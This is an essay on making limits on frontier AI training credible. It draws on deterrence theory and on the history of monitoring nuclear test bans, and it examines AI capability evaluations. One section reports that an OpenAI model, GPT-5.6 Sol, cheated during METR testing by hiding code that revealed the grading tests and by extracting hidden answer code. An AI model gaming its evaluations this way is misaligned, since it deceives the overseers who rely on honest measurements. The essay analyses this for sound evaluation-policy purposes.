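# Making declared limits on frontier AI training credible

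## What makes a declared limit credible

A declared limit on AI training is a public statement of how capable an AI system may become, or how much computation may go into training it, and of what happens if someone exceeds the limit. AI companies have written such limits into their safety policies, legislatures have written them into law, and researchers have drafted treaties that would bind states to them. The limits apply to "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They are meant to prompt a response before a model can do serious damage, for instance by guiding a novice through building a biological weapon.

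A declared limit is credible when the party it addresses believes that whoever made the commitment would be able and willing to carry it out when the time comes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals about its use of advanced AI, uses much the same definition. A limit is easy to announce, but whoever enforces it takes a loss or a risk at that moment. A company that stops work on a model loses ground to competitors who carry on. A government that halts a domestic developer gives up some of the economic and military benefit it was hoping for, and a government that attacks a foreign data centre risks a war. The party the limit addresses can see this too, and may conclude that the enforcer will find a reason not to act.

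A declared limit is hardest to make credible when a company sets it for itself, because the same company trains the model, tests it, decides whether it has crossed the limit, and bears the losses from stopping.

### Training runs and two kinds of threshold

Most limits attach to the training run, the continuous computation that produces or substantially improves a model. A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training passes text through the model in small units, known as tokens, and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. Engineers count the work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of them a single addition or multiplication. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter in making its prediction, and the training procedure performs about four more in working out how to correct the parameters.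 This gives the usual estimate:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This estimate covers the main phase of training. Later phases, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes, need a separate count.

A compute threshold limits the number of operations used to train a model. It is convenient because a developer who has chosen the model's size and the amount of data knows before the run begins whether it will exceed the threshold. An outsider can in principle estimate the number of operations too, from the number of chips and how long they ran. But this number is only a proxy for how dangerous a model is. Better training methods can produce a more dangerous model from the same number of operations, and a large model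 may turn out to be harmless.

A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, so it refers directly to the danger. The main example in the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 primer on "if-then commitments" is a model that could advise a malicious actor well enough to give the actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. If a model has this "tripwire" capability, the developer must delay deployment, or even development, until certain safeguards are in place. By mid-2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published policies along these lines.

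It is hard to tell whether a model has reached a capability threshold. A direct test of the Carnegie example would require amateurs to build and release a weapon. Evaluators use easier and safer tasks instead, and a developer can leave a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that the capability is near. The results still depend on how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's best performance, and a model may gain abilities after training if someone connects it to new tools. Choosing a capability threshold over the other kind therefore partly means accepting a less accurate measurement of something more relevant.

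### Seven conditions and four questions

Limits of this sort work, if they work, by deterrence: they make an action less attractive by attaching a cost to it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws on the literature of military deterrence for a list of seven conditions. The institute wrote the list to test Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, but it applies to other limits with little change. In plain words:

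1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the line.
2. The enforcer can tell when somebody crosses it.
3. The enforcer can explain clearly where the line runs.
4. The enforcer has the means to respond.
5. The enforcer would use those means in spite of the cost to itself.
6. The response would cost the violator more than the violation brings in.
7. The potential violator takes costs and benefits into account when it decides.

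The list reduces to four questions about any declared limit. The first is what its author declared, which covers where the line was placed and how clear it was (conditions 1 and 3). The second is how anyone would observe a crossing (condition 2). The third is what response the author promised, and whether it is both feasible and severe enough (conditions 4 and 6). The fourth is what happened when somebody reached the line, or what would happen if somebody did. Only this last question reveals whether the enforcer had the will to act and whether the other side was paying attention (conditions 5 and 7).

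The response can deter violations in two ways. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail; MIRI's example is supplying weapons to an ally, which makes an attack on that ally less likely to succeed. Deterrence by punishment threatens penalties beyond the failure of the act, such as economic sanctions, so that even a successful violator would be worse off. For AI training, switching off the chips mid-run would be denial, and a fine would be punishment.

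### When a violation pays

Several of the conditions fit into one inequality. Take as the starting point a situation in which everybody keeps to the limit, and count the value of this situation as zero. Suppose that a violator gains G if it escapes any response, and ends up C below the starting point if the enforcer responds. Let p be the probability that the enforcer detects the violation, and r the probability that the enforcer, having detected it, carries out the promised response. The response then follows with probability p × r, and the violator can expect

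(1 − p × r) × G − (p × r) × C

Violation does not pay when this is less than zero, which rearranges to

p × r > G / (G + C)

With G = 10 and C = 30, the product of the two probabilities must exceed 10/40, or 0.25, for the limit to hold. An enforcer with excellent monitoring but weak resolve might have p = 0.9 and r = 0.2. The product is then 0.18, and the violator can expect a profit of 0.82 × 10 − 0.18 × 30 = 2.8. Even perfect detection would raise the product only to 0.2. If the enforcer instead acted on three in ten detected violations, the product would be 0.27 and the limit would hold.

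Students of arms control reached this conclusion long before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Iklé (1960) examined the case of a potential violator who fears detection only if the consequences would outweigh the gain. The consequences he discussed ranged from the reaction of world opinion to military measures by the injured country, which could either restore the position it would have held without the agreement or go further. A year later he asked, "After detection—what?", and Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, still regarded this as the fundamental question about compliance with arms control.

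All four quantities are the violator's estimates, and for AI the estimate of G is especially doubtful. MIRI points out that some strategists say the first state to build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, would gain lasting dominance over all rivals. If G is 90 and C is still 30, the product must exceed 0.75, so an enforcer who detects nine violations in ten must respond to more than eight in ten of those it detects. The value of zero assigned to compliance is also doubtful, because a state that suspects its rival of cheating expects to fall behind if it keeps to the limit. If falling behind would mean a loss of L, the right-hand side becomes (G + L)/(G + C), and with L = 15 in the original example the requirement rises from 0.25 to 0.625. Limits on one party are therefore easier to sustain when that party can see that the others are keeping to theirs.

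The inequality may understate deterrence because it treats the violator as indifferent to risk, whereas governments often dislike it. MIRI acknowledges that a high chance of losing an enormous investment might deter a cautious leadership even when the expected return is positive. It is hard to know how far to rely on this effect, because the same uncertainty can also push leaders to assume the worst and gamble.

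### The response has to come in time

The inequality leaves out time, which is a serious omission for AI. A trained model is a file that its owner can easily copy to other sites, and destroying the data centre where it was trained does not remove the copies. A response meant as denial therefore works only if the enforcer can detect the violation, decide and act before the violator finishes training and copies the model. Suppose a forbidden run lasts 90 days, inspectors visit every 60 days and the enforcing government takes 45 days to decide. If the run begins just after a visit, inspectors find it on day 60 and the response comes on day 105, when the model has been in use for about two weeks.

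A late response also makes deterrence harder. Suppose the loss of 30 in the earlier example consisted of penalties, and the violator also had to surrender the model. If the enforcer acts too late to take the model away, the violator keeps its gain of 10, its net loss shrinks to 20, and the product of the probabilities must exceed 0.33 instead of 0.25. If the promised response was denial alone, a late response imposes no loss. Even on time, denial alone requires a higher product than heavy penalties do. If the violator loses only the 5 it spent on the run, the product must exceed 10/15, or about 0.67, and this threshold approaches 1 as the spending shrinks relative to the gain. This fits MIRI's observation that denial tends to be the more stable strategy but may deter too little unless it makes failure nearly certain.

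*Timely inspection and deterrence*, a game theory paper, models a contest between an inspector and an inspected party in which violations must be detected within a "critical time", the longest delay that still allows the agreement to achieve its aim. An enforcer can gain more time by setting the limit at an earlier stage of AI development. MIRI favours this and suggests limiting the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, although this would delay some of the benefits of AI. It argues that a limit set at fully automated AI research would leave almost no margin between the violation and the harm.

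### Binding oneself in advance

Raising p is largely a technical matter. Raising r is harder, because once a violation has happened, the enforcer can no longer deter it and would only make itself worse off by responding. Schelling (1956) gave the classic account of how to deal with this problem in *An Essay on Bargaining*. A party that would rather not carry out a threat can still benefit from binding itself to do so, since a threat that works never needs to be carried out. Commitment, in his sense, is a voluntary and irreversible surrender of freedom of choice, made visible to the other side.

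Schelling gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Saying "$16,000 and no more" achieves nothing, because the seller knows the buyer would go higher. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He would then lose by paying more, and he can prove this by showing the seller the contract. Schelling noticed that the seller could still offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer. A company that binds itself through its own board, or through a policy it can amend, has a similar weakness because it can easily be released from its commitment.

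Much of Schelling's essay reads like advice on drafting limits. It says a threat should leave as little as possible to judgment. If the limit is vague, both sides will want to avoid the consequences when the time comes to decide, and will find grounds for saying that nobody crossed it. Schelling's example is the American agency that ran Marshall Plan aid, which announced in 1950 that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the others. Because it had never fixed the base amounts, no one could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the plan was hard to believe. He also advised attaching penalties to visible deeds, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it, even when those deeds do not matter in themselves. A compute threshold follows this advice by limiting the computing power used in training, rather than the harm a model might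 do. Capability thresholds are closer to the real concern but leave much more to judgment.

Both kinds, however, conflict with another piece of his advice, which was to avoid defining a transgression by one critical amount. When harm builds up gradually, an opponent can advance in steps too small to justify a drastic response, and a small penalty for each step is more credible than one large penalty at the end. AI capability also grows gradually, which allows the same tactic. MIRI uses the usual name for it, salami slicing.

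Scholars dispute whether governments bind themselves in practice. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues from Cold War crises that leaders make flexible commitments instead, because a binding promise could drag them into the wrong war. His evidence concerns war, where a mistake can be ruinous, whereas needlessly pausing a training run does far less harm. But the motive is general, since anyone who declares a limit years ahead must fear that it will turn out to be in the wrong place, and so has a reason to leave a way out.

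### Four kinds of costly signal

A party that does not bind itself can still make its intentions believable by sending a costly signal, an act that would be too costly for a party with other intentions. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they create costs that they will suffer later if they fail to follow through, typically imposed by their own public. They sink costs when they incur them immediately, as in mobilising troops. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that these kinds differ both in when the cost falls and in whether it depends on later conduct, and that Fearon's distinction left out the other two combinations.

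| | Cost is the same whatever the sender does later | Cost depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk cost: mobilising troops | Reducible cost: building bomb shelters |
| **Paid later** | Installment cost: maintaining a nuclear base abroad | Tied hands: a public pledge that voters will punish a leader for breaking |

A nuclear base in an ally's territory has to be guarded and staffed year after year, and the continuing expense is evidence that the commitment is meant to last. Shelters are expensive to build, but they make war less damaging for the country that has them, which makes its threat to fight easier to believe. Real signals usually mix the types; mobilisation, for example, also improves an army's chances if war comes. In survey experiments with 1,707 American adults, Quek found that all four types improved credibility when the cost was high, and that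 signals with reducible costs did so even when the cost was low.

Reducible costs could help make AI limits credible. Patell and Guest propose that a state place assets in escrow, which it would recover if it kept its promise and forfeit if it did not. A developer could do something similar by setting aside enough cash to pay its staff through a long halt, which would make its pledge to halt cheaper to keep. Tied hands are more familiar, but they work only if there is an audience. As Schelling observed of reputations in general, people can hold a party to its word only if they learn both what it promised and what it did. A company that tests its models in private controls what others learn about what it did.

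Sunk and installment costs look weakest when the potential gain is very large. Patell and Guest argue that a state planning to exploit a decisive lead in AI would pay these costs as readily as a state with no such plan, because paying buys it time and leaves its later choices unchanged. A cost that depends on later conduct does change those choices, but it must be large relative to G to work, and nobody has yet put up a deposit that large.

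## Limits on nuclear tests and how they were monitored

Nuclear test treaties are easier to verify than limits on AI training in one respect, because they forbid explosions, which instruments in other countries can record. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union argued for three decades about what the instruments could show and how much doubt each side should tolerate.

The first limit on nuclear tests was informal. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year from the end of October, after the Soviet Union promised to stop if nobody else tested. Kimball and Boese (2003) recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* that the pause lasted nearly three years. The only penalty for ending it was that the other side would resume testing too. The Soviet Union resumed atmospheric tests in September 1961, and President Kennedy authorised underground tests the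 same month and atmospheric ones the following April. The four nuclear powers of the time carried out a record 178 tests in 1962.

### Three inspections or seven

An explosion in the open air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect. An underground explosion leaves mainly a seismic signal, which seismologists in the early 1960s could not always distinguish from that of an earthquake. A ban on underground tests therefore seemed to require inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

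The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over the number of inspections. According to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 in 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three, then withdrew the offer in November 1961. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven a year, and the Soviet side was again talking of two or three. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, considered anything above three to be spying. A newspaper report of April 1963, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described an attempted compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years, but the attempt failed. When American and British negotiators met Khrushchev in Moscow on 15 July, he compared American assurances to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon, and he refused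 even one inspection.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay that draws lessons for AI from arms control, points out that the figures of three and seven inspections a year were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. Some invented numbers show how little the difference may have mattered. Suppose that 50 tremors a year look suspicious and that inspectors choose among them at random. A secret test then has a 6 per cent chance of being inspected with three visits and a 14 per cent chance with seven. Both are below the 25 per cent that the first worked example of deterrence required. If better seismology cut the number of suspicious tremors to ten, three visits would give a 30 per cent chance. In practice, inspectors would go to the most suspicious sites first, which raises all these figures, but better instruments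 would still improve the odds.

The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, this removed the need for inspections, and they finished the text in less than two weeks. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where monitoring was easy. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons development, because Kennedy had won the support of his military chiefs by promising them a vigorous programme of underground tests.

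### A limit of 150 kilotons

In July 1974, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped the yield of underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy a test releases, and 150 kilotons is equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

The 150-kiloton limit owed little to the science of monitoring. A member of one delegation recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that the negotiators left the number to the two leaders, expecting something like 100, 200 or 300 kilotons. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) describe how the American side arrived at its figure. Fred Iklé, who had asked what should follow detection and now ran the government's arms control agency, recommended 75. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Overnight his secretary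 of state, Henry Kissinger, learned that the defense secretary insisted on at least 150, and raised the offer. Van der Vink and Paine write that seismic stations outside the testing country could readily have monitored any of the three limits. They think 150 won because it interfered least with the American weapons programme.

The treaty's limit applied only from the end of March 1976, which gave both sides time to prepare. Before then, the United States tested new warheads at roughly two to seven times the future limit, and American officials assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same. An understanding attached to the treaty, nicknamed the "whoops" clause, allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, since designers cannot predict a yield exactly.

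Neither government promised a particular response to a larger breach. Presidents Nixon and Ford relied on the judgment that monitors would notice a series of tests above the limit, and that a single undetected test would not bring enough military advantage to matter. In the terms used earlier, p was high for violations with a large G and low only where G was small.

### From magnitude to yield

To estimate a yield, seismologists begin with the P wave, a compression wave that travels through the body of the Earth and usually reaches a distant station first. They divide its largest amplitude by the duration of one cycle, take the logarithm to base ten, and add a correction for the distance the wave has travelled. The average over many stations is the magnitude. They then convert it with a formula fitted to past explosions of known size:

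magnitude = a + b × log(yield in kilotons)

The constants a and b depend on the rock around and beneath the test site. The American government kept the values it used secret, but researchers have published others. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote these for the Nevada test site and for the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan:

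Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log(yield)

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log(yield)

The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so a Soviet test exactly at the 150-kiloton limit has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.082. An analyst who has only the Nevada formula would solve 6.082 = 3.92 + 0.81 × log(yield), which gives a log(yield) of 2.669 and a yield of about 467 kilotons. A lawful test would therefore appear to be about three times the limit.

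This happens because the upper mantle under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the P wave, whereas the old, cold rock under Semipalatinsk transmits it well. American seismologists had seen the same effect in 1965, when the government set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island and the formula based on Nevada tests gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

The remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the magnitude of each Soviet test before applying the Nevada formula. With the constants above, the estimate for a 150-kiloton test depends on this correction as follows:

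| Subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 467 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 264 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |

According to Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, the American government adopted a correction of 0.2 in 1977, although the evidence already pointed to at least 0.4. The scientific panel that advised the Air Force's monitoring centre had agreed unanimously that a correction was necessary, but it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. The smaller correction made missed violations less likely but false accusations more likely. The government later raised the correction several times.

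Surface waves offered a check because they largely bypass the hot rock. Evernden and Marsh estimated the yields of 33 Soviet tests from both P waves and surface waves. Without a correction, the P waves gave yields three to four times as large. The two sets of estimates agreed after Evernden and Marsh subtracted about 0.45 from the P-wave magnitudes for Semipalatinsk and 0.35 for the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya. Five of the largest tests still averaged about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh accepted that these might have gone slightly over the limit, but an error in the formula or unusual rock could also explain the excess.

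### Accusations of cheating

As soon as the 150-kiloton limit took effect, American estimates put Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested in private, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. From 1981 until 1990, the US executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union in public of "likely" violations.

The accusers distrusted the correction itself. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that Carter's officials had introduced it to avoid a confrontation, and that it made tests of around 300 kilotons lawful. The timing makes this somewhat plausible. But the Alaskan explosion had shown the need for a correction years before the treaty existed, and surface-wave measurements suggested that the official figure was too small.

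Officials also misinterpreted the random error in seismic estimates. They described the estimates as accurate to a factor of two, which means that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Witnesses from the Defense Department told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But if the true yield were 300 kilotons, fewer than one test in 40 would be measured at 150 or less, and the tester could not know in advance which one. If a country tested repeatedly at 300 kilotons, about half the measurements would be above 300. If the errors were independent, the chance of five measurements in a row falling below 300 would be 1 in 32.

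A country that obeys the limit can still appear to break it. About half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will be estimated above 150, so a high estimate by itself is weak evidence of a violation. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the limit. The same methods gave estimates above the limit for about as many American tests. The study concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed American warheads and had no obvious reason to favour the Soviet side, had already reached the same conclusion.

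None of this settled the dispute in Washington. In June 1988 the director of the arms control agency told Congress that the government aimed to verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt and, because it could not yet do so, said a violation was likely. That reasoning treats uncertainty as evidence of a violation. Van der Vink and Paine go further and argue that officials who wanted to keep testing used the dispute to delay a complete ban. They show that the White House rejected a proposal for seismic stations inside the Soviet Union while complaining that seismologists had no data from there. Both had a stake in the argument, since van der Vink directed the study for Congress and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had put up its own stations around the Soviet test site. But a former Pentagon official made much the same point about the strategy in print in 1988.

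The accusations had surprisingly little effect on testing. For fourteen years the United States kept to an unratified limit that it said the other side was probably breaking. It responded by demanding a better way to measure tests, rather than by resuming larger ones.

### Measuring the same explosions

The protocol to the 1974 treaty already required each side to hand over geological data and the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area, which would have let the other side calibrate its formula for estimating yields. But the exchange was to follow ratification, and the Senate withheld its consent partly because it doubted the measurements that this data would have improved.

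President Reagan wanted to use a different method, CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the nuclear device. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed that the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. It needs careful preparation, since an error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the device can shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons. It also can't measure a secret test, because inspectors must be there beforehand. Seismologists could have approached the same accuracy by calibrating the Soviet test site and combining several kinds of seismic wave. Two independent methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two are accurate to within a factor of 1.6 when combined, and three are accurate to within 1.5.

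In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try out the methods together on tests of 100 to 150 kilotons, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. In this Joint Verification Experiment, scientists from both countries measured one explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. An American participant told the newspaper, in *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, that his side had never before seen Soviet yields or rock samples.

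According to the *Washington Post*, CORRTEX measured the American explosion in Nevada at about 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently above the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, which was within the limit. American officials replied that the test had complied, and they may well have been right, because the excess in the CORRTEX readings was within the method's normal error. They had been reluctant to accept measurement error as an explanation for Soviet tests.

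After the second explosion, the White House said that CORRTEX had been shown to work (Reagan Library, 1988). Negotiators then wrote a new protocol that, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, combined seismic and shock-wave measurements for the larger tests. In its annual report to Congress in February 1990, the government no longer alleged "likely" violations and referred only to what past evidence had suggested. The Senate consented unanimously in September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. High-yield tests mattered less by then than in 1974, because missiles had become more accurate and designers had become better at extrapolating from small explosions.

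### The complete ban and North Korea

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, so monitors no longer have to show that a test exceeded a set yield, but they must recognise very small tests. The Group of Scientific Experts, a body of government seismologists from both sides of the Cold War that began meeting in Geneva in 1976, did much of the preparation. Daley credits it with two decades of work on concepts later used in the treaty's verification system, most of it before any government had agreed to a ban.

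The system's plan calls for 321 monitoring stations around the world. Of these, 170 record seismic waves, 11 monitor for underwater explosions, 60 detect low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles, and some of these 80 also test for radioactive gases. An organisation in Vienna collects the data and passes it to member states, which decide for themselves whether anyone has broken the rules.

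The monitoring network's designers aimed to detect an explosion of about one kiloton anywhere on Earth, and in many regions the network does better. By the formula for the Semipalatinsk test site, a one-kiloton explosion produces a seismic magnitude of 4.45. A country could muffle a test by exploding the device in a large underground cavity, which the Office of Technology Assessment considered feasible in salt for explosions of less than 10 kilotons. A fully muffled test of about five kilotons would register at a magnitude of only 3 to 3.5. Mining blasts appear to interfere less at this level than seismologists once feared, when they expected several an hour to swamp the network. Khalturin and colleagues report that these blasts produce about a hundred times fewer detectable signals than the formula for nuclear tests predicts, partly because mining companies fire many small charges in sequence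 rather than one large one.

The treaty is still not in force. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists 178 ratifications, but all 44 named states must ratify before the treaty takes effect, and the United States, China and North Korea are among those that have not. Until then, no on-site inspections can take place under the treaty, and each one would need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of its executive council.

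North Korea never signed the treaty, but its nuclear tests have served as trials of the monitoring network. The first, on 9 October 2006, had a magnitude of about 4.1. The Semipalatinsk formula would put its yield at roughly a third of a kiloton, but this figure is only a guide because no outsider has calibrated the North Korean site. More than 20 stations recorded the explosion, although the network was still incomplete, and two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon. North Korea announced the test itself, so the network did not have to uncover a secret, but the detection showed that it could register a test of less than a kiloton.

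Five days after the explosion, the United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions in Resolution 1718 and demanded that North Korea conduct no further tests. North Korea conducted five more, in 2009, 2013, 2016 (twice) and 2017. The network detected all of them, the last at a magnitude of about 6.1. The Council responded to each test with additional sanctions, 8 to 82 days later.

Detection was therefore close to certain, and a response followed every test, but the penalty was too small. North Korea's leaders evidently preferred having both the weapons and the sanctions to having neither. That makes C negative in the earlier inequality, so no probability of detection is high enough to deter. Sanctions may have slowed the programme by making materials harder to buy. A military strike might have hurt North Korea more, but it would have risked a war on the Korean peninsula, and no government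 was willing to start one over a test.

The monitors had four advantages. A test happens at one moment in one place, unlike the years of design work behind it. Its seismic waves cross borders, so a station in Norway could measure explosions in Kazakhstan without Soviet permission. Monitors could use a known physical relation to estimate the yield from those waves, whereas an AI model gives off no comparable signal of what it can do. The fourth advantage was shared calibration, which required the cooperation of the country being monitored and began only in 1988, fourteen years after the two governments had first agreed to it.

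## Testing whether a model has crossed a capability threshold

The measured ability of an AI model depends on which tasks the tester picks, what software connects the model to them, how much work the model may do and how the tester scores it. In 2026, such choices changed the measured ability of a single model by factors of seven and twenty. By comparison, the rock under Semipalatinsk had distorted seismic estimates of nuclear test yields by a factor of about three.

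### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the model should complete with a given reliability. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may need much less time.

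METR's testers time people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, they then run the model about eight times on each task and fit a curve that relates its success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can take this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 120 minutes and k is 1, the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a two-hour task and an 80% chance at a 30-minute one. Its 50% horizon is therefore two hours but its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, so a limit written in terms of time horizons would have to specify the success rate.

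*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% horizon. It gave OpenAI's o3 model a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks to keep up with newer models (METR, 2026).

METR (2026) wrote the same month that the error in its horizon estimates has usually been about a factor of two in each direction. That matches the accuracy claimed for seismic estimates of Soviet tests, but METR's error has grown because the latest models complete so many of the tasks that few are left for finding where they fail. The horizon also depends heavily on the type of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks.

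### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would be used to mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its 50% horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

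| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Each treatment has a drawback. A model that takes a shortcut might have completed the task without it, so counting every shortcut as a failure can understate the model's ability. Counting shortcuts as successes credits the model with work it did not do, although breaking into a hidden test takes skill that is relevant to a threshold for cyberattacks. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which were the most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

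METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol had not reached the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion seems reasonable, but the time horizon contributed little to it, and some of the other evidence came from Sol's developer. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions at OpenAI's request.

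### Two scores on the same day

A model needs software, which testers call a harness, to present each task, carry out the actions it chooses and manage what it remembers. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's new flagship model with two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

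The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the "Provider Adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. These two figures also differ in how much reasoning the model could do before answering, but a comparison at equal settings shows much the same gap:

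| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the 99.9 per cent run compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7 per cent run. A limit set at 80 per cent would have classed Astra as safe with one harness and dangerous with the other. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of turning on the same two features for Sol.

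ARC Prize publishes both figures because the standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Comparing one model's score on the standard harness with another's score on the adapter is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced a widely reported comparison, 99.9 per cent for Astra against 7.8 per cent for Sol, to results from different harnesses. For a safety threshold, the higher figure is usually the relevant one, since anyone who wants to misuse a model will choose the software that works best.

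### What ten attempts can establish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later saved version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

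It looks as if the success rate had doubled, but ten attempts give only a rough idea of it. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval contains every true success rate that could plausibly have produced the observed result:

| Successes in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals overlap widely. If both versions were equally good and 9 of their 20 attempts succeeded in total, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37 per cent of the time. A real improvement is still likely, because the newer version also finished AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

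Whether ten attempts are enough depends on how the threshold is worded. A single success is enough to show that a model has crossed it if the threshold is being able to complete such an attack at all. But if the threshold is succeeding at least half the time, neither three successes nor six would show whether the model has crossed it, because a model with a true success rate of exactly 50 per cent would succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts 17 per cent of the time, and in six or more 38 per cent of the time.

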